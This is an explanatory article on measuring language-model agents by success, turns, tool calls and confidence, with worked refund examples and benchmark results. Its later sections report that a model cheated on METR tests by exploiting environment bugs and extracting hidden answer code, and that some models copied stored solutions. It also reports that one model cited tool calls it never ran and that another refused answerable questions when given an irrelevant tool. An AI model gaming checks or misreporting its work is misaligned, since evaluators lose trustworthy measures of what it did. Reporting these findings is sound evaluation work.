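# Evaluating language-model agents on success, turns, tool calls and reported confidence when information is missing, misleading or adversarial

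## What a controlling language model decides, and the measures that describe it

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model works through a task one step at a time, calling software tools and exchanging messages with a person, instead of writing a single reply and stopping. Handling returns for a shop is a typical job; so is tracking down a fault in a piece of code. At every step the model can act on what it already has or spend effort finding out more. That choice gets harder when the information in front of it is incomplete or wrong, or when somebody has planted it to mislead. Evaluators have mostly recorded whether the agent finished the job. The way the model steered towards that result leaves marks elsewhere: in the number of steps, in the calls to tools and questions to the person, and in how sure the agent claims to be at the end. (Steering a task is all that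 "control" means here. The supervision of AI systems by people goes by the same name and is a separate subject.)

### The loop and the moves open to the model

The model only reads and writes text. Ordinary software around it, called the harness, gathers what the model will read (the request, the company's rules and the record so far), runs any tool call the model writes, adds the result to the record and calls the model again. Tools are functions such as a search through a shop's orders. The user is the person who wants something done, and in many tests another language model plays that part as a simulated user. One attempt at one task is an episode, and one move by the model is a turn. A turn cap cuts off episodes that run too long. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a customer-service benchmark, allowed 30 agent actions, counting both tool calls and messages to the user.

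At each turn the model can:

- act, which changes something outside the conversation, such as paying out a refund;
- look up, which fetches information the agent lacks;
- ask, which puts a clarification request to the user, for information or for permission;
- verify, which tests information the agent already has, through a second source or a recalculation;
- answer, which delivers a final result and ends the episode;
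- decline, which ends the episode without doing the task, by refusing, handing over to a human colleague or reporting that the task is impossible.

The same tool call can be a lookup in one episode and a verification in another, depending on what information the agent already had, and a log of calls does not record which it was. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) divides calls into reads, writes and messages, a coarser division that does not require guessing their purpose.

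The rule by which the model picks its next move is its control policy, or policy for short. Formally, a policy π takes the history so far and returns a move:

aₜ₊₁ = π(x, a₁, o₁, …, aₜ, oₜ)

Here x is the request, each a is a past move and each o is what came back. Language models usually sample their output, so in practice π gives a probability to every possible next move. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) writes it that way. A policy can come from training, from instructions in the prompt or from code in the harness. Customer-service benchmarks also use "policy" for the company's written rules, which are part of what the agent reads.

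Decision theorists would call this a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The agent cannot see the state of the world directly. Its actions change the state or reveal something about it, and its reward depends on the outcome. The agent's knowledge takes the form of a belief, which assigns a probability to each state the world might be in. *Model-based Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Management* (2013) treated conversation as a POMDP in which the user's intention is part of the hidden state. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) extended the framework to two players, an agent and a user, who each have tools, with only one moving per turn. The match is imperfect because a language model, unlike a textbook POMDP solver, does not keep its belief as explicit numbers unless somebody makes it write them down. An evaluator can therefore infer the model's beliefs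 only from what it does and what it reports.

### A refund with two matching orders

Suppose a customer asks a shop's agent to refund a kettle. The agent searches her account and finds two kettle orders, A and B. Based on her wording, the probability that she means A is 0.6. A correct refund scores 1, refunding the wrong order scores −3, and declining scores 0. Asking the customer a question subtracts 0.1 for her time. Fetching the delivery notes subtracts 0.05, and the notes identify the right order 80% of the time and otherwise reveal nothing. Assume, generously, that the customer answers correctly and the notes never mislead.

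| Policy | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Refund A at once | 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 | −0.60 |
| Decline | – | 0 |
| Look up; decline if still unclear | 0.8 × 1 − 0.05 | 0.75 |
| Ask, then refund | 1 − 0.1 | 0.90 |
| Look up; ask only if still unclear | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (1 − 0.1) − 0.05 | 0.93 |

Refunding A is more likely than not to succeed, but it is the worst option on the list, worse even than doing nothing. The lookup is worthwhile because it carries a penalty of 0.05 and, in four cases out of five, avoids a question with a penalty of 0.1, which reduces the expected penalty from questions by 0.08. If the notes settled the matter less than half the time, the agent would do better to ask immediately.

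### The value of information

What makes the question worth 0.1 is that the answer can change what the agent does next. Decision theory has a measure for this, the value of information, which Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, trace to Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961) and Howard (1966) and apply to language-model agents. Let V(b) be the expected value of the best final move under belief b. For a question q,

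VoI(q) = (expected V after the answer) − V(b)

and the agent should ask only if VoI(q) exceeds the cost of asking. In the refund case the best final move under the starting belief is to decline, so V(b) = 0. The customer's answer lifts the expected value to 1, hence VoI = 1 and the net gain is 0.90. Had the shop forbidden declining, V(b) would be −0.6 and the same question would be worth 1.6.

Applied one step at a time, the formula gets this example slightly wrong because it values each move as though the final decision came right after. The lookup scores 0.8 − 0.05 = 0.75 and the question scores 0.90, so an agent following the formula would ask the question. Looking up first and asking only if needed would score 0.93. The loss is only 0.03 here, but it would grow to 0.11 if asking the question subtracted 0.2 from the score.

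The example also gives a threshold for acting without asking. If the penalty is L for a wrong refund and c for a question, the agent should act without asking only when its chance of error is below c / (1 + L). Here that is 0.1 / 4, so the agent should ask unless it is at least 97.5% sure. If a wrong refund carried no penalty, 90% would be enough. No single confidence threshold suits both shops, and Dong and colleagues make the same criticism of agents that ask whenever their confidence drops below a fixed number.

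Their experiments partly support the alternative. The agent assigned a probability to each thing the user might want, simulated the possible replies to each candidate question and computed the net value of asking it. One task was a guessing game in which the answer was either an animal (1 point for a correct guess) or a medical diagnosis (10 points). With Gemini 2.5 Flash and a deduction of 0.05 points per question, the method scored 5.01 on average, against 3.65 for the best of the tuned alternatives. With a deduction of 0.10 it scored lower than the best alternative, 1.38 against 2.28, and with a deduction of 0.20 it scored −0.96, while an agent that never asked scored 0. An agent that computes the value of information correctly cannot do worse on average than one that never asks. Sampling noise aside, the likely cause is the model's own probabilities, which the researchers found less reliable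 for diagnoses than for animals.

Ding and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by a different method. In their simplest task, a prize sits in one of several boxes, and every check of a box multiplies the eventual reward by γ. The best policy is to commit to a box once its probability of holding the prize is above γ, and until then to check the most likely box. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, could follow this rule when the prompt contained the probabilities. In more realistic tasks, the model had to judge for itself whether it knew a fact or how a data file was laid out. Both prompted agents and agents trained with reinforcement learning fell short of the best policy in these tasks, and they improved once the researchers supplied an estimate of the relevant probabilities, so estimating the probabilities seems to be harder for these agents than calculating what to do with them.

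### One episode, read off its log

Here is the record of an episode in which the delivery notes did not help. Every policy in the example starts with the same search, so the sum does not include it.

| Turn | Move | Result | Cost or gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Look up: search the customer's orders | Two matches, A and B | – |
| 2 | Look up: fetch the delivery notes | Nothing that separates A from B | −0.05 |
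| 3 | Ask: which order the customer means | The customer names A | −0.10 |
| 4 | Act: refund A | The payment system accepts | +1.00 |
| 5 | Answer: confirm the refund; report 95% confidence | Episode ends | – |

The run was a success because the agent both produced the required result (completion) and broke no rules (compliance). The agent took five turns, made three tool calls, asked the user for clarification once, and reported a confidence of 0.95. Its net gain was 0.85.

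Suppose another agent refunds A right after the search and also reports 95%. It also succeeds, in three turns and two tool calls, without bothering the customer, for a net gain of 1. It matches or beats the careful agent on every measure in this episode, but its policy loses 0.6 per request on average, while the careful agent's gains 0.93. The difference shows only over repeated requests, because the guessing agent refunds the wrong order about forty times in a hundred.

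No single measure is sufficient, even when the tests are repeated. A success rate scores both a refusal and a wrong refund as zero, although the shop would much prefer the refusal. It can also miss rule violations along the way. Yao and colleagues score an episode by comparing the shop's final database with the correct one and checking that the agent's messages contain the required facts. They acknowledge that an agent could break the rules by issuing a return without the customer's explicit confirmation and still get full marks. Turn counts can make agents that guess or give up look efficient, and so can tool-call counts. Of the three models that Cao and colleagues ran on τ-bench, Kimi-K2-Thinking made the fewest calls, about seven per task, but also left out the most required actions, about 0.7 per task against 0.2 to 0.3 for the others. An agent that guesses, succeeds 60% of the time and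 always reports 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but it still loses money on every batch of refunds.

### Separating a bad estimate from a bad decision

When an agent refunds the wrong order, it may have misjudged how likely that order was to be the right one, or it may have judged the probability correctly and acted anyway. These errors need different fixes, but outcome measures cannot distinguish them. Sun (2026), in *Decision-Centric Design for LLM Systems*, proposes building agents in a way that makes the difference visible. One component estimates signals, such as the probability that the agent has enough information to proceed. A fixed rule uses these signals to choose an action, such as answering, clarifying, retrieving or escalating, and another component carries it out.

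Sun compared this design with a prompted agent, in which a single model call both judges and chooses. One test used questions whose answer was missing from the first batch of retrieved passages but would turn up if the system kept searching. The prompted agent had found the answer when it stopped on 12% of these questions, and the separated one on 86% (the paper's results table has 14% and 88%). In 64% of the prompted agent's failures, the model correctly stated that the passages lacked the answer but stopped anyway, so the fault lay in its decision to stop. The success rate should be reported with the number of searches, because a system that always searched to the limit would score 100% on these questions by construction.

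The separation also helped locate a different kind of fault. In a calendar-booking task with one detail missing, Llama 3 8B had a 75% success rate. In the logs, the estimator had identified the missing detail and the rule had correctly chosen to ask, but the component that wrote the question asked about something the user had already given. Restricting that component to the missing details raised the success rate to 100%.

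The experiments used small models, with ten runs per calendar scenario and fifty questions per retrieval group. Stronger models may well need the scaffolding less, as Sun acknowledges. One of the most striking gaps, 100% against 35% in a search for a person in a database, comes from an unequal comparison, because the separated system kept an up-to-date list of remaining candidates that the prompted agent could not see. The retrieval result is more convincing because both systems in that test used the same model, passages and moves.

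### Where joint measures of success and cost come from

Weighing success against effort is older than language models. In the 1990s two telephone systems for train timetables posed the problem neatly. One made callers confirm what it had heard and got more journeys right. The other slipped the confirmation into its next question, and its conversations were about half as long. In 1997 Walker, Litman and colleagues, in *PARADISE*, proposed a way to compare them:

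performance = α·N(κ) − Σ wᵢ·N(cᵢ)

The term κ is the share of details conveyed correctly, corrected for chance agreement. Each cᵢ is a cost, such as the number of utterances or of repairs to misunderstandings, and N puts κ and the costs on a common scale. The weights come from a regression on users' satisfaction ratings, so the evaluator does not have to invent a penalty for each question, as was done in the refund example. In the paper's worked example, which uses made-up data, repairs had about twice the weight of success (0.78 versus 0.40), and the quicker but less accurate system scored higher.

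The survey *Recent Advances and Challenges in Task-oriented Dialog System* (2020) found that most evaluations still followed this framework. Researchers who trained dialogue systems by reinforcement learning often set the reward values by hand. According to *Is the User Enjoying the Conversation?* (2021), the most common reward was −1 for every turn and +20 for giving the user the right information. With those values, an extra question increases the expected reward if it raises the chance of success by more than five percentage points, and a wrong answer is penalized no more than no answer.

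Tool-and-user benchmarks for language models kept the conversation but mostly left the effort involved out of the headline score. In τ-bench, the agent serves a simulated user and works on a database only through tools. The score is based on the end result, along with pass^k, the chance that all of k runs succeed. τ²-Bench gave the simulated user tools as well, and success fell by around 20% when agents had to guide a user instead of doing everything themselves. Conversations have also grown much faster than the number of tool calls the tasks require. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) lists ToolTalk, from 2023, at 2 to 10 turns and 3.4 necessary tool calls per task, and τ-bench at 30 to 50 turns and 3.0 calls.

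The turn count matters more now that so much of an episode is spent talking. But Cao and colleagues observed in 2026 that benchmarks typically leave out the number of turns and how much clarification the user has to provide, so a success in 20 turns scores the same as a success in 3. Their own retail results show that these measures add information to the success rate. GPT-5 and Kimi-K2-Thinking both averaged about 24 turns, with success rates of 79% and 61%. Mistral-Large-3 succeeded more often than Kimi, at 68%, but needed about seven user messages per task, compared with about five for the other two.

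## Scoring success and counting turns and tool calls

A count of turns or tool calls means little unless we know whether the episode succeeded. We use an outcome check to decide this, and the check can be wrong in several ways.

### Checking the end result

The most dependable checks ignore the conversation and look at what the agent left behind. Yao and colleagues score each τ-bench episode as a product:

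r = r_action × r_output

Here r_action is 1 if the final database is identical to the correct one, r_output is 1 if the agent's messages contain every fact the customer needed, and each is otherwise 0. In one retail task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items. The shop allows only the return or the exchange, and she wants to know how much each would save her. The agent passes if its only change to the database is the return and its messages include "54.04" and "41.64", regardless of what it looks up along the way.

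This works only if exactly one final state is correct. If the simulated customer has no instruction about where her refund should go, she may name a credit card in one run and a gift card in the next, and an agent that makes no mistakes will still fail one of the two runs. Yao and colleagues rewrote the customers' instructions until each task had only one correct outcome. They also ran every retail task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and inspected the tasks it rarely or never passed.

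*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents a checklist for this kind of care and applies it to ten popular benchmarks. The checklist covers whether a pass means that the agent did the task (outcome validity) and whether only an agent with the tested ability can do it (task validity). Seven of the ten benchmarks had flaws in outcome validity, and seven had flaws in task validity. For database checks, the paper recommends accepting every state that a correct agent could produce and checking records the agent had no reason to touch. Text matching can wrongly pass an agent that lists every possible answer, or one that writes "you will not save 54.04", which contains the required string.

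Even a perfect database check misses some violations. In the kettle example, the agent must refund order A, and it must not refund order B or refund anything before the customer has confirmed. The final database shows whether B was refunded but not whether the customer confirmed first, so the evaluator also has to check the sequence of events in the log. The evaluator should record completion and compliance separately, because an agent that does nothing and an agent that refunds without permission both fail on the combined score but need different fixes.

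Cao and colleagues measured how much a completion score can miss. They had GPT-5 read each τ-bench episode and judge six things: whether the agent followed the company's rules, described those rules correctly, did what it claimed to have done, reported data accurately, respected the customer's stated wishes and answered their questions. They counted a success only if it passed all six checks.

| Success rate | GPT-5 | Kimi-K2-Thinking | Mistral-Large-3 |
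|---|---|---|---|
| Retail, as τ-bench scores it | 79% | 61% | 68% |
| Retail, after the six checks | 58% | 27% | 16% |
| Airline, as τ-bench scores it | 60% | 48% | 40% |
| Airline, after the six checks | 44% | 30% | 9% |

The gate removes between 27% and 78% of successes, depending on the model and domain, and Mistral drops from second place to last in retail. The reliability of these figures depends on the judge, which was also one of the three agents being tested. The researchers reviewed all 131 airline successes that the judge had rejected and agreed with it in 94% to 95% of cases. That review gives an estimate of false alarms but not of missed violations. Cao and colleagues list the gate's strictness as a limitation, since misdescribing a rule disqualifies an episode just as an unauthorized refund does. But Mistral's drop isn't only due to loose wording, because its actions also broke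 the company's rules more often than the other agents' did. Counting only actions, the retail compliance rates over all episodes were 91% for GPT-5, 73% for Kimi and 50% for Mistral.

### Tasks where the right outcome is to change nothing

Some airline customers in τ-bench ask for things the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse and leave the database unchanged, so an agent that does nothing also ends with the correct database. Zhu and colleagues tested an agent that returned only empty responses. It passed 38% of the airline tasks, compared with 35% for an agent built on GPT-4o. Cao and colleagues also found accidental passes, because the simulated customer sometimes confirmed an action and ended the conversation in the same message, before the agent could carry it out.

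A refusal should count as correct only if the log shows that the agent looked up the ticket and its message gives the actual reason. Evaluations should report success rates separately for tasks that call for action and tasks that call for refusal, so that a do-nothing agent's 0% on the first isn't masked by its score on the second. Running such an agent as a baseline takes little effort and reveals the problem before anyone publishes a ranking.

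Tasks that call for a question need similar treatment. If the customer can supply the missing detail, the final state still decides the outcome. But the kettle agent that refunds A without asking reaches the correct state 60% of the time, so the evaluator has to write a rule in advance for whether that counts as success. The rule might be, for instance, that the agent must not refund an order until something has identified it. If nobody can supply the detail, the agent should end with a message that names what is missing, and the checker must be able to recognize such a message.

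### Success over repeated runs

An agent that passes once may fail the next time, since both the agent and the simulated user produce varying text. Yao and colleagues therefore run each task n times, count the c successes, and estimate two quantities:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The formula for pass^k gives the share of those choices that contain only successes, which estimates the chance that k new runs would all succeed. The formula for pass@k subtracts the share that contain only failures from 1, which estimates the chance that at least one of k new runs would succeed.

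Take a task with 6 successes in 8 runs. There are 56 ways to choose three runs, and 20 of them contain only successes, so pass^3 is 20/56, or 0.36. Cubing the success rate gives 0.75³, or 0.42, and this method overestimates pass^3 on average. For a smaller example, suppose the true success rate is 0.5, so that two runs both succeed with probability 0.25, and the evaluator makes two runs. The counting formula gives 1 when both runs succeed and 0 otherwise, so it averages 0.25. The squared success rate is 1 with probability 1/4, 0.25 with probability 1/2 and 0 otherwise, so it averages 1/4 × 1 + 1/2 × 0.25 = 0.375.

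For the same 8 runs, pass@3 is 1, because only two runs failed and any three must include a success. Pass@k is relevant when a programmer can run tests on several attempts and keep the one that works. Customer service calls for pass^k, because a shop can't issue the same refund several times and keep the best result.

Evaluators should compute pass^k for each task and then average over tasks, because agents with the same overall success rate can have different pass^k scores. An agent with a 75% chance on every task has a true pass^3 of 0.42. An agent that always passes half of the tasks and passes the other half 50% of the time also has a 75% success rate, but its pass^3 is 0.56. Real agents look more like the second example. GPT-5's retail success rate in Cao and colleagues' tests was 79%, which would imply a pass^4 of 39% if every task were equally hard. The measured pass^4 was 58%, so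 its failures must have been concentrated in particular tasks. When all four runs also had to pass the six checks, GPT-5's score fell to 24%, while Kimi scored 4% and Mistral 3%.

### How many turns a success takes

Unlike success, the number of turns needed to complete a task can't be measured in every episode. Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks with a cap of 12 turns.

| How the episode ended | Turn at which it ended |
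|---|---|
| Correct resolution | 3, 4, 4, 6, 9 |
| Wrong final answer | 2, 2, 5 |
| Cut off at the cap | 12, 12 |

The usual summary is the mean over successes, 26 turns divided by 5, or 5.2. It accurately describes how long successful episodes took, but it is a misleading measure of efficiency because an agent can lower it by failing every task that takes long. A tighter cap can also lower it. With a cap of 8, the success at turn 9 would become a cut-off episode, and the mean would fall to 4.25 even though the agent succeeded less often.

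Turns per success is the number of turns used in all episodes, including failures, divided by the number of successes. The ten episodes used 59 turns (26 in successes, 9 in wrong answers and 24 in cut-off episodes) and produced five successes, which gives 11.8 turns per success. Dividing the mean episode length, 5.9 turns, by the success rate, 0.5, gives the same result. The measure also depends on the turn cap, which should therefore be reported with it. If the cap were 20 and the two cut-off episodes reached it, the figure would rise to 15.

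Neither number shows how success accumulates over time. A shop that hands customers to a human after six turns would want to know what share of requests the agent has resolved by then. Medical statisticians developed survival analysis for such questions. It handles data in which some people never experience the event during the study. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) applied it to agents in a language-model version of the marshmallow test. At each of 20 steps, the agent could take a small reward and end the episode, or wait for a larger one. The event was taking the small reward. An agent that never took it was "censored" at step 20, meaning only that the event had not happened when observation ended.

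From 84,540 episodes, they drew Kaplan–Meier curves. The Kaplan–Meier method takes, at each step where an event occurs, the share of episodes still running that got through that step without it, and multiplies these shares together. The product estimates the chance of lasting that long. The area under the curve is the restricted mean, here the average number of steps an agent waited within the 20 available, which came to 16.5. They also modelled the hazard, which is the chance of giving in at step t for an agent that has lasted until then:

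log(hₜ / (1 − hₜ)) = αₜ + Xβ

The αₜ terms give each step its own baseline, and β measures how conditions such as the model or the prompt shift the odds. The hazard distinguishes an agent that gives in immediately from one that gives in at a late step, which a terminal failure rate would not do.

### Wrong answers compete with correct ones

The marshmallow task has one way to end early. A customer-service episode has at least two, and this is where Kaplan–Meier goes wrong. Treat resolution as the event in the ten-episode example, and treat the wrong answers as censored at turns 2, 2 and 5. Eight episodes are still running at turn 3, when one resolves. The calculation continues with two of seven at turn 4, one of four at turn 6 and one of three at turn 9:

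7/8 × 5/7 × 3/4 × 2/3 = 0.31

That leaves an estimated 69% resolved by turn 12. But the agent resolved five tasks out of ten.

The method assumes that a censored episode would have had the same chances later on as the episodes that kept going. This is reasonable when a study ends or a patient moves away. It makes no sense for an episode that ended in a wrong answer, which is a competing event because the episode can then never resolve. Satagopan, Ben-Porat and colleagues (2004), in *A note on competing risks in survival data analysis*, give the example of a breast cancer study in which a patient dies of something else. She can no longer die of breast cancer, so treating her as censored distorts the estimate. *Pitfalls and perils of survival analysis under incorrect assumptions*, which works with COVID-19 deaths, shows that Kaplan–Meier overestimates how often the event of interest happens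 when competing events are censored.

*Modelling competing risks in nephrology research* describes numbers like the 69% as probabilities in an imaginary world without the other events, which is not what a reader would expect. Here, that means a world where the agent never gives a wrong answer and the three spoiled episodes go on to behave like the rest. No data can test the second assumption, as *Competing risks data in clinical oncology* points out for patients, and it is hard to believe for agents because the tasks that provoke hasty wrong answers are probably not typical. The estimate can also rise when the agent does worse. If the agent had given wrong answers at turn 8 in the two episodes that ran into the cap, only one episode would have been left at turn 9, and its resolution would have raised the Kaplan–Meier estimate from 69% to 100%.

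The right tool is the cumulative incidence function. Satagopan and colleagues compute it in two steps. Start with the share of episodes still running just before each turn, counting every kind of ending as an exit. Then multiply that share by the fraction of running episodes that resolve at the turn, and add up the results:

F(t) = Σ S(s − 1) × dₛ / nₛ, summed over turns s up to t

S(s − 1) is the share of episodes still running after turn s − 1, nₛ is the number running at turn s, and dₛ is the number that resolve at that turn. The same sum with wrong answers in place of resolutions gives the incidence of wrong answers.

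| Turn | Still running | Share running beforehand | Added to "resolved" | Added to "wrong" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 1.0 | – | 2/10 × 1.0 = 0.2 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.8 | 1/8 × 0.8 = 0.1 | – |
| 4 | 7 | 0.7 | 2/7 × 0.7 = 0.2 | – |
| 5 | 5 | 0.5 | – | 1/5 × 0.5 = 0.1 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.4 | 1/4 × 0.4 = 0.1 | – |
| 9 | 3 | 0.3 | 1/3 × 0.3 = 0.1 | – |
| Total by turn 12 | | | 0.5 | 0.3 |

By turn 12, the agent has resolved 50% of tasks and gotten 30% wrong, and 20% are still open. By turn 6, when the shop would step in, it has resolved 40%. The shares of resolved, wrong and open tasks always add up to 100%, which makes a plot of them easy to read.

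The estimator gives the same answers as simple counting here, but it becomes useful when something outside the agent interrupts an episode. Suppose the server crashed at turn 7 in one of the two episodes that never resolved. Counting that episode as a failure would blame the agent for the crash. The estimator instead treats it as censored, so two episodes rather than three are running at turn 9, the last step adds 1/2 × 0.3 = 0.15, and the total comes to 55%. This is valid only if crashes are unrelated to how the agent is doing. If the agent crashed the server by flooding it with requests, the crash should be counted as an outcome of the episode.

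### Sorting the tool calls

A total number of tool calls mixes work with waste. An evaluator can sort most calls into four classes from the log:

- needed: it fetches information or makes a change that the task requires and that the agent does not yet have;
- redundant: it repeats an earlier call although nothing has changed since, or returns something with no bearing on the task;
- failed: it comes back with an error, because the agent picked a tool that doesn't exist, say, or filled in an argument wrongly;
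- verifying: it tests information the agent already has.

Failed calls are the easiest to spot. *ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) subdivides faults by the stage at which they arise, whether in the choice of tool, the format of the call and its arguments, or the handling of the result. Redundant and verifying calls are harder to tell apart, since both retrieve something the agent has already seen. One workable rule is to count a call as verifying if its result could have contradicted what the agent believed. Under this rule, fetching the same record again immediately is redundant unless there was reason to doubt the first result, as when a tool returns corrupted data.

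Required calls that the agent never made don't appear in the log, so the evaluator has to compare the log with a list of the calls the task requires. Suppose that each task in the ten episodes requires a search and a refund, and that the calls were as follows.

| Outcome | Episodes | Needed | Redundant | Failed | Verifying | Calls per episode | Required calls skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
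| Correct | 5 | 10 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3.6 | 0 |
| Wrong answer | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.7 | 3 |
| Cut off | 2 | 2 | 14 | 6 | 0 | 11.0 | 2 |

The overall average of 4.5 calls per episode isn't typical of any of the three groups. Episodes with wrong answers had the fewest calls; in these, the agent searched for the order but never paid the refund. If a new version of this agent averaged 3 calls, it might have stopped repeating itself or it might be giving up sooner, and readers could only tell which from the average for each outcome.

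In Cao and colleagues' results, Kimi made the fewest calls and omitted the most actions. Even with so few calls, it scored lowest on the airline tasks for avoiding redundant and irrelevant ones, at 0.76 against 0.94 for GPT-5 and 0.89 for Mistral, because it kept repeating identical calls.

### Tools called for nothing, and tools not called

Whether a tool call is needed depends on the model, since a strong model can solve some problems unaided that a weak one needs a calculator for. Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, therefore had each model attempt a set of school arithmetic problems eight times without tools, and counted a problem as simple for that model if it was right at least half the time. They then let each model choose whether to use tools. The six commercially served and large open models in their top group averaged 0.53 calls on simple problems and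 0.58 on hard ones, so difficulty hardly affected how often they used a tool. With tools available, their accuracy fell from 93% to 86% on simple problems and rose from 16% to 46% on hard ones.

Some of that pattern may be regression to the mean. If the same runs were used to sort the problems and to measure no-tool accuracy, some problems were classed as simple because the model got lucky and others as hard because it got unlucky. Accuracy in new runs would then move back toward the average, with or without tools. A follow-up is less prone to this because it estimated each model's ability from 1,024 runs per problem. In that study, Qwen3-8B still averaged 2.2 tool calls on problems it solved more than 90% of the time without tools, and its accuracy fell when it used tools on problems it could already solve reliably.

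Training seems to be one cause. Reinforcement learning that rewards only the correct final answer doesn't penalize tool calls, so the agent has no reason to weigh lookups in the way the refund example illustrates. Zeng and colleagues found that tool-calling turns grew by 65% over such a training run. When they added efficiency to the reward, these turns fell by 67% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 61% for a 32-billion-parameter one, without loss of accuracy.

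Soni (2026), in *ToolFailBench*, found nearly the opposite fault. The benchmark has 750 questions that require a tool and 250 that do not, in fields such as finance and medicine. When a question requires a tool, the tool returns a made-up value that differs from what a model might remember, which makes answers from memory detectable. Soni classified the answers of 19 models by a vote among a fixed set of rules and two language-model judges.

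| Share of questions | Grok-4.3 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen2.5-72B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool required: called it and used the result | 86% | 79% | 79% | 63% |
| Tool required: never called it | 12% | 16% | 19% | 24% |
| Tool required: called it, ignored the result | 2% | 4% | 2% | 11% |
| No tool required: called one anyway | 1% | 0% | 0% | 78% |

Grok-4.3 had the best score. On questions that required a tool, not calling it was the most common failure for 18 of the 19 models. On questions that required no tool, all but two Llama 3.1 models called a tool less than 2% of the time. Accuracy on these questions differed by 89 percentage points between Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, which are about the same size, so size alone does not explain how well a model avoids unnecessary tool calls.

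These results conflict less than they appear to. Soni's prompt specified when to call a tool and when to answer directly, whereas Zeng and colleagues left the choice open, and models may well be better at following a rule about tools than at judging when they need one. Llama models call tools unnecessarily in both studies. The tasks also differ, and a tool call is easier to justify for arithmetic that a model might get wrong than for a question with a plainly known answer. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) accounts for this by including easy tasks that most models solve without tools, hard tasks that most cannot, and intermediate tasks that they sometimes solve.

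An agent can also fail because of a tool it doesn't call. In *When Tools Get in the Way*, Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked six models 500 simple questions, first with no tool and then with a related tool that could not help. One question, for example, was which instrument measures wind speed, and the tool reported current weather. Correct answers fell from 98.2% to 63.5%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite dropped from 99.4% to 23.4%, although it called the tool in only 7.8% of cases. When offered the weather tool, it replied that it could only provide weather information, evidently treating the tool as a limit on what it was allowed to answer. Grok 4.1 Fast called the tool twice as often, in 16% of cases, and got every question right.

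A benchmark that only checked whether agents leave irrelevant tools alone would have rated Flash-Lite as almost perfect. Adding one sentence about the tool's scope to the prompt brought Flash-Lite back to 64.4%, though across the models it also reduced tool use on some questions that needed the tool. The researchers asked each question only once per condition, and their judge came from the same family as three of the models, but neither weakness could plausibly produce a drop of 76 points.

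An agent's account of its tool calls sometimes differs from the record. Soni left the small model glm-4-9b out of the main ranking because it executed no calls on the questions that required them. Yet several of its answers cited a tool by name and gave plausible values. Counts should therefore come from the harness, which records what ran, and never from the agent's description.

### When the scoring is at fault

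All of this assumes that a pass means the model solved the task. SWE-bench Pro, a widely used programming benchmark, shows how badly that assumption can fail. Its tasks come from the history of real software projects. The model reads a description of a feature, writes the code, and passes if hidden tests succeed. In February 2026, OpenAI dropped an older benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, and recommended SWE-bench Pro in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). It retracted the recommendation in July. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken.

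An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks, which were then reviewed in two separate ways. In one, software agents with access to the code examined each task several times and a researcher made the final decision, which identified 200 broken tasks (27.4% of all tasks). In the other, five engineers reviewed each task, and this identified 249 (34.1%). In some broken tasks, working code fails because the tests require details that the description never mentions, or because the description leaves out requirements that the tests enforce. In others, the tests check so little that incomplete code passes. The rest have descriptions that point to the wrong behaviour. Nobody reviewed the tasks that the filter didn't flag, so the true share of broken tasks could be higher.

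The best score on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task would score 70%, so at least ten points of the 80.3% must come from broken tasks. Tests that check too little could explain some of those points, and copying could explain more. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the analysis firm Artificial Analysis had already removed the benchmark from its rankings after finding that some models took solutions from the projects' stored history.

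Copying of this kind succeeds by breaking rules, and how evaluators score it can matter more than anything else in an evaluation. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. It then estimates a model's time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had run on the same harness. The model exploited bugs in the test environment or used prohibited methods. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

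| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

The estimates differ by a factor of more than twenty for the same model on the same runs. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data on several of the long tasks that are most informative, and it repeats the Kaplan–Meier mistake of assuming that the removed episodes would have gone like the others. Counting them as failures may underestimate the model, because it might have managed the task without cheating. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond its competitors, which is a reason not to take the highest figure at face value.

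METR also believes that the wording of the prompts and tasks influences how often a model cheats, so the cheating rate may partly reflect the test rather than the model. If an evaluator records completion and rule-breaking separately for every episode, anyone who disagrees with how the headline score treats rule-breaking can recompute it without running the agent again.

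## Building scenarios with missing or ambiguous information

An agent that fails a task with a missing detail might have failed the complete version too. To check whether the missing detail caused the failure, an evaluator can start with a task the agent can already do, remove one detail and run both versions.

### Making the incomplete version

The kettle refund shows the procedure.

1. Choose a task that the agent solves reliably with full information. Here the customer writes "please refund the kettle in order A", and the agent does so in nearly every run.
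2. List the facts the solution depends on: which order she means, whether she has confirmed, which tool pays refunds and what the shop's rules allow.
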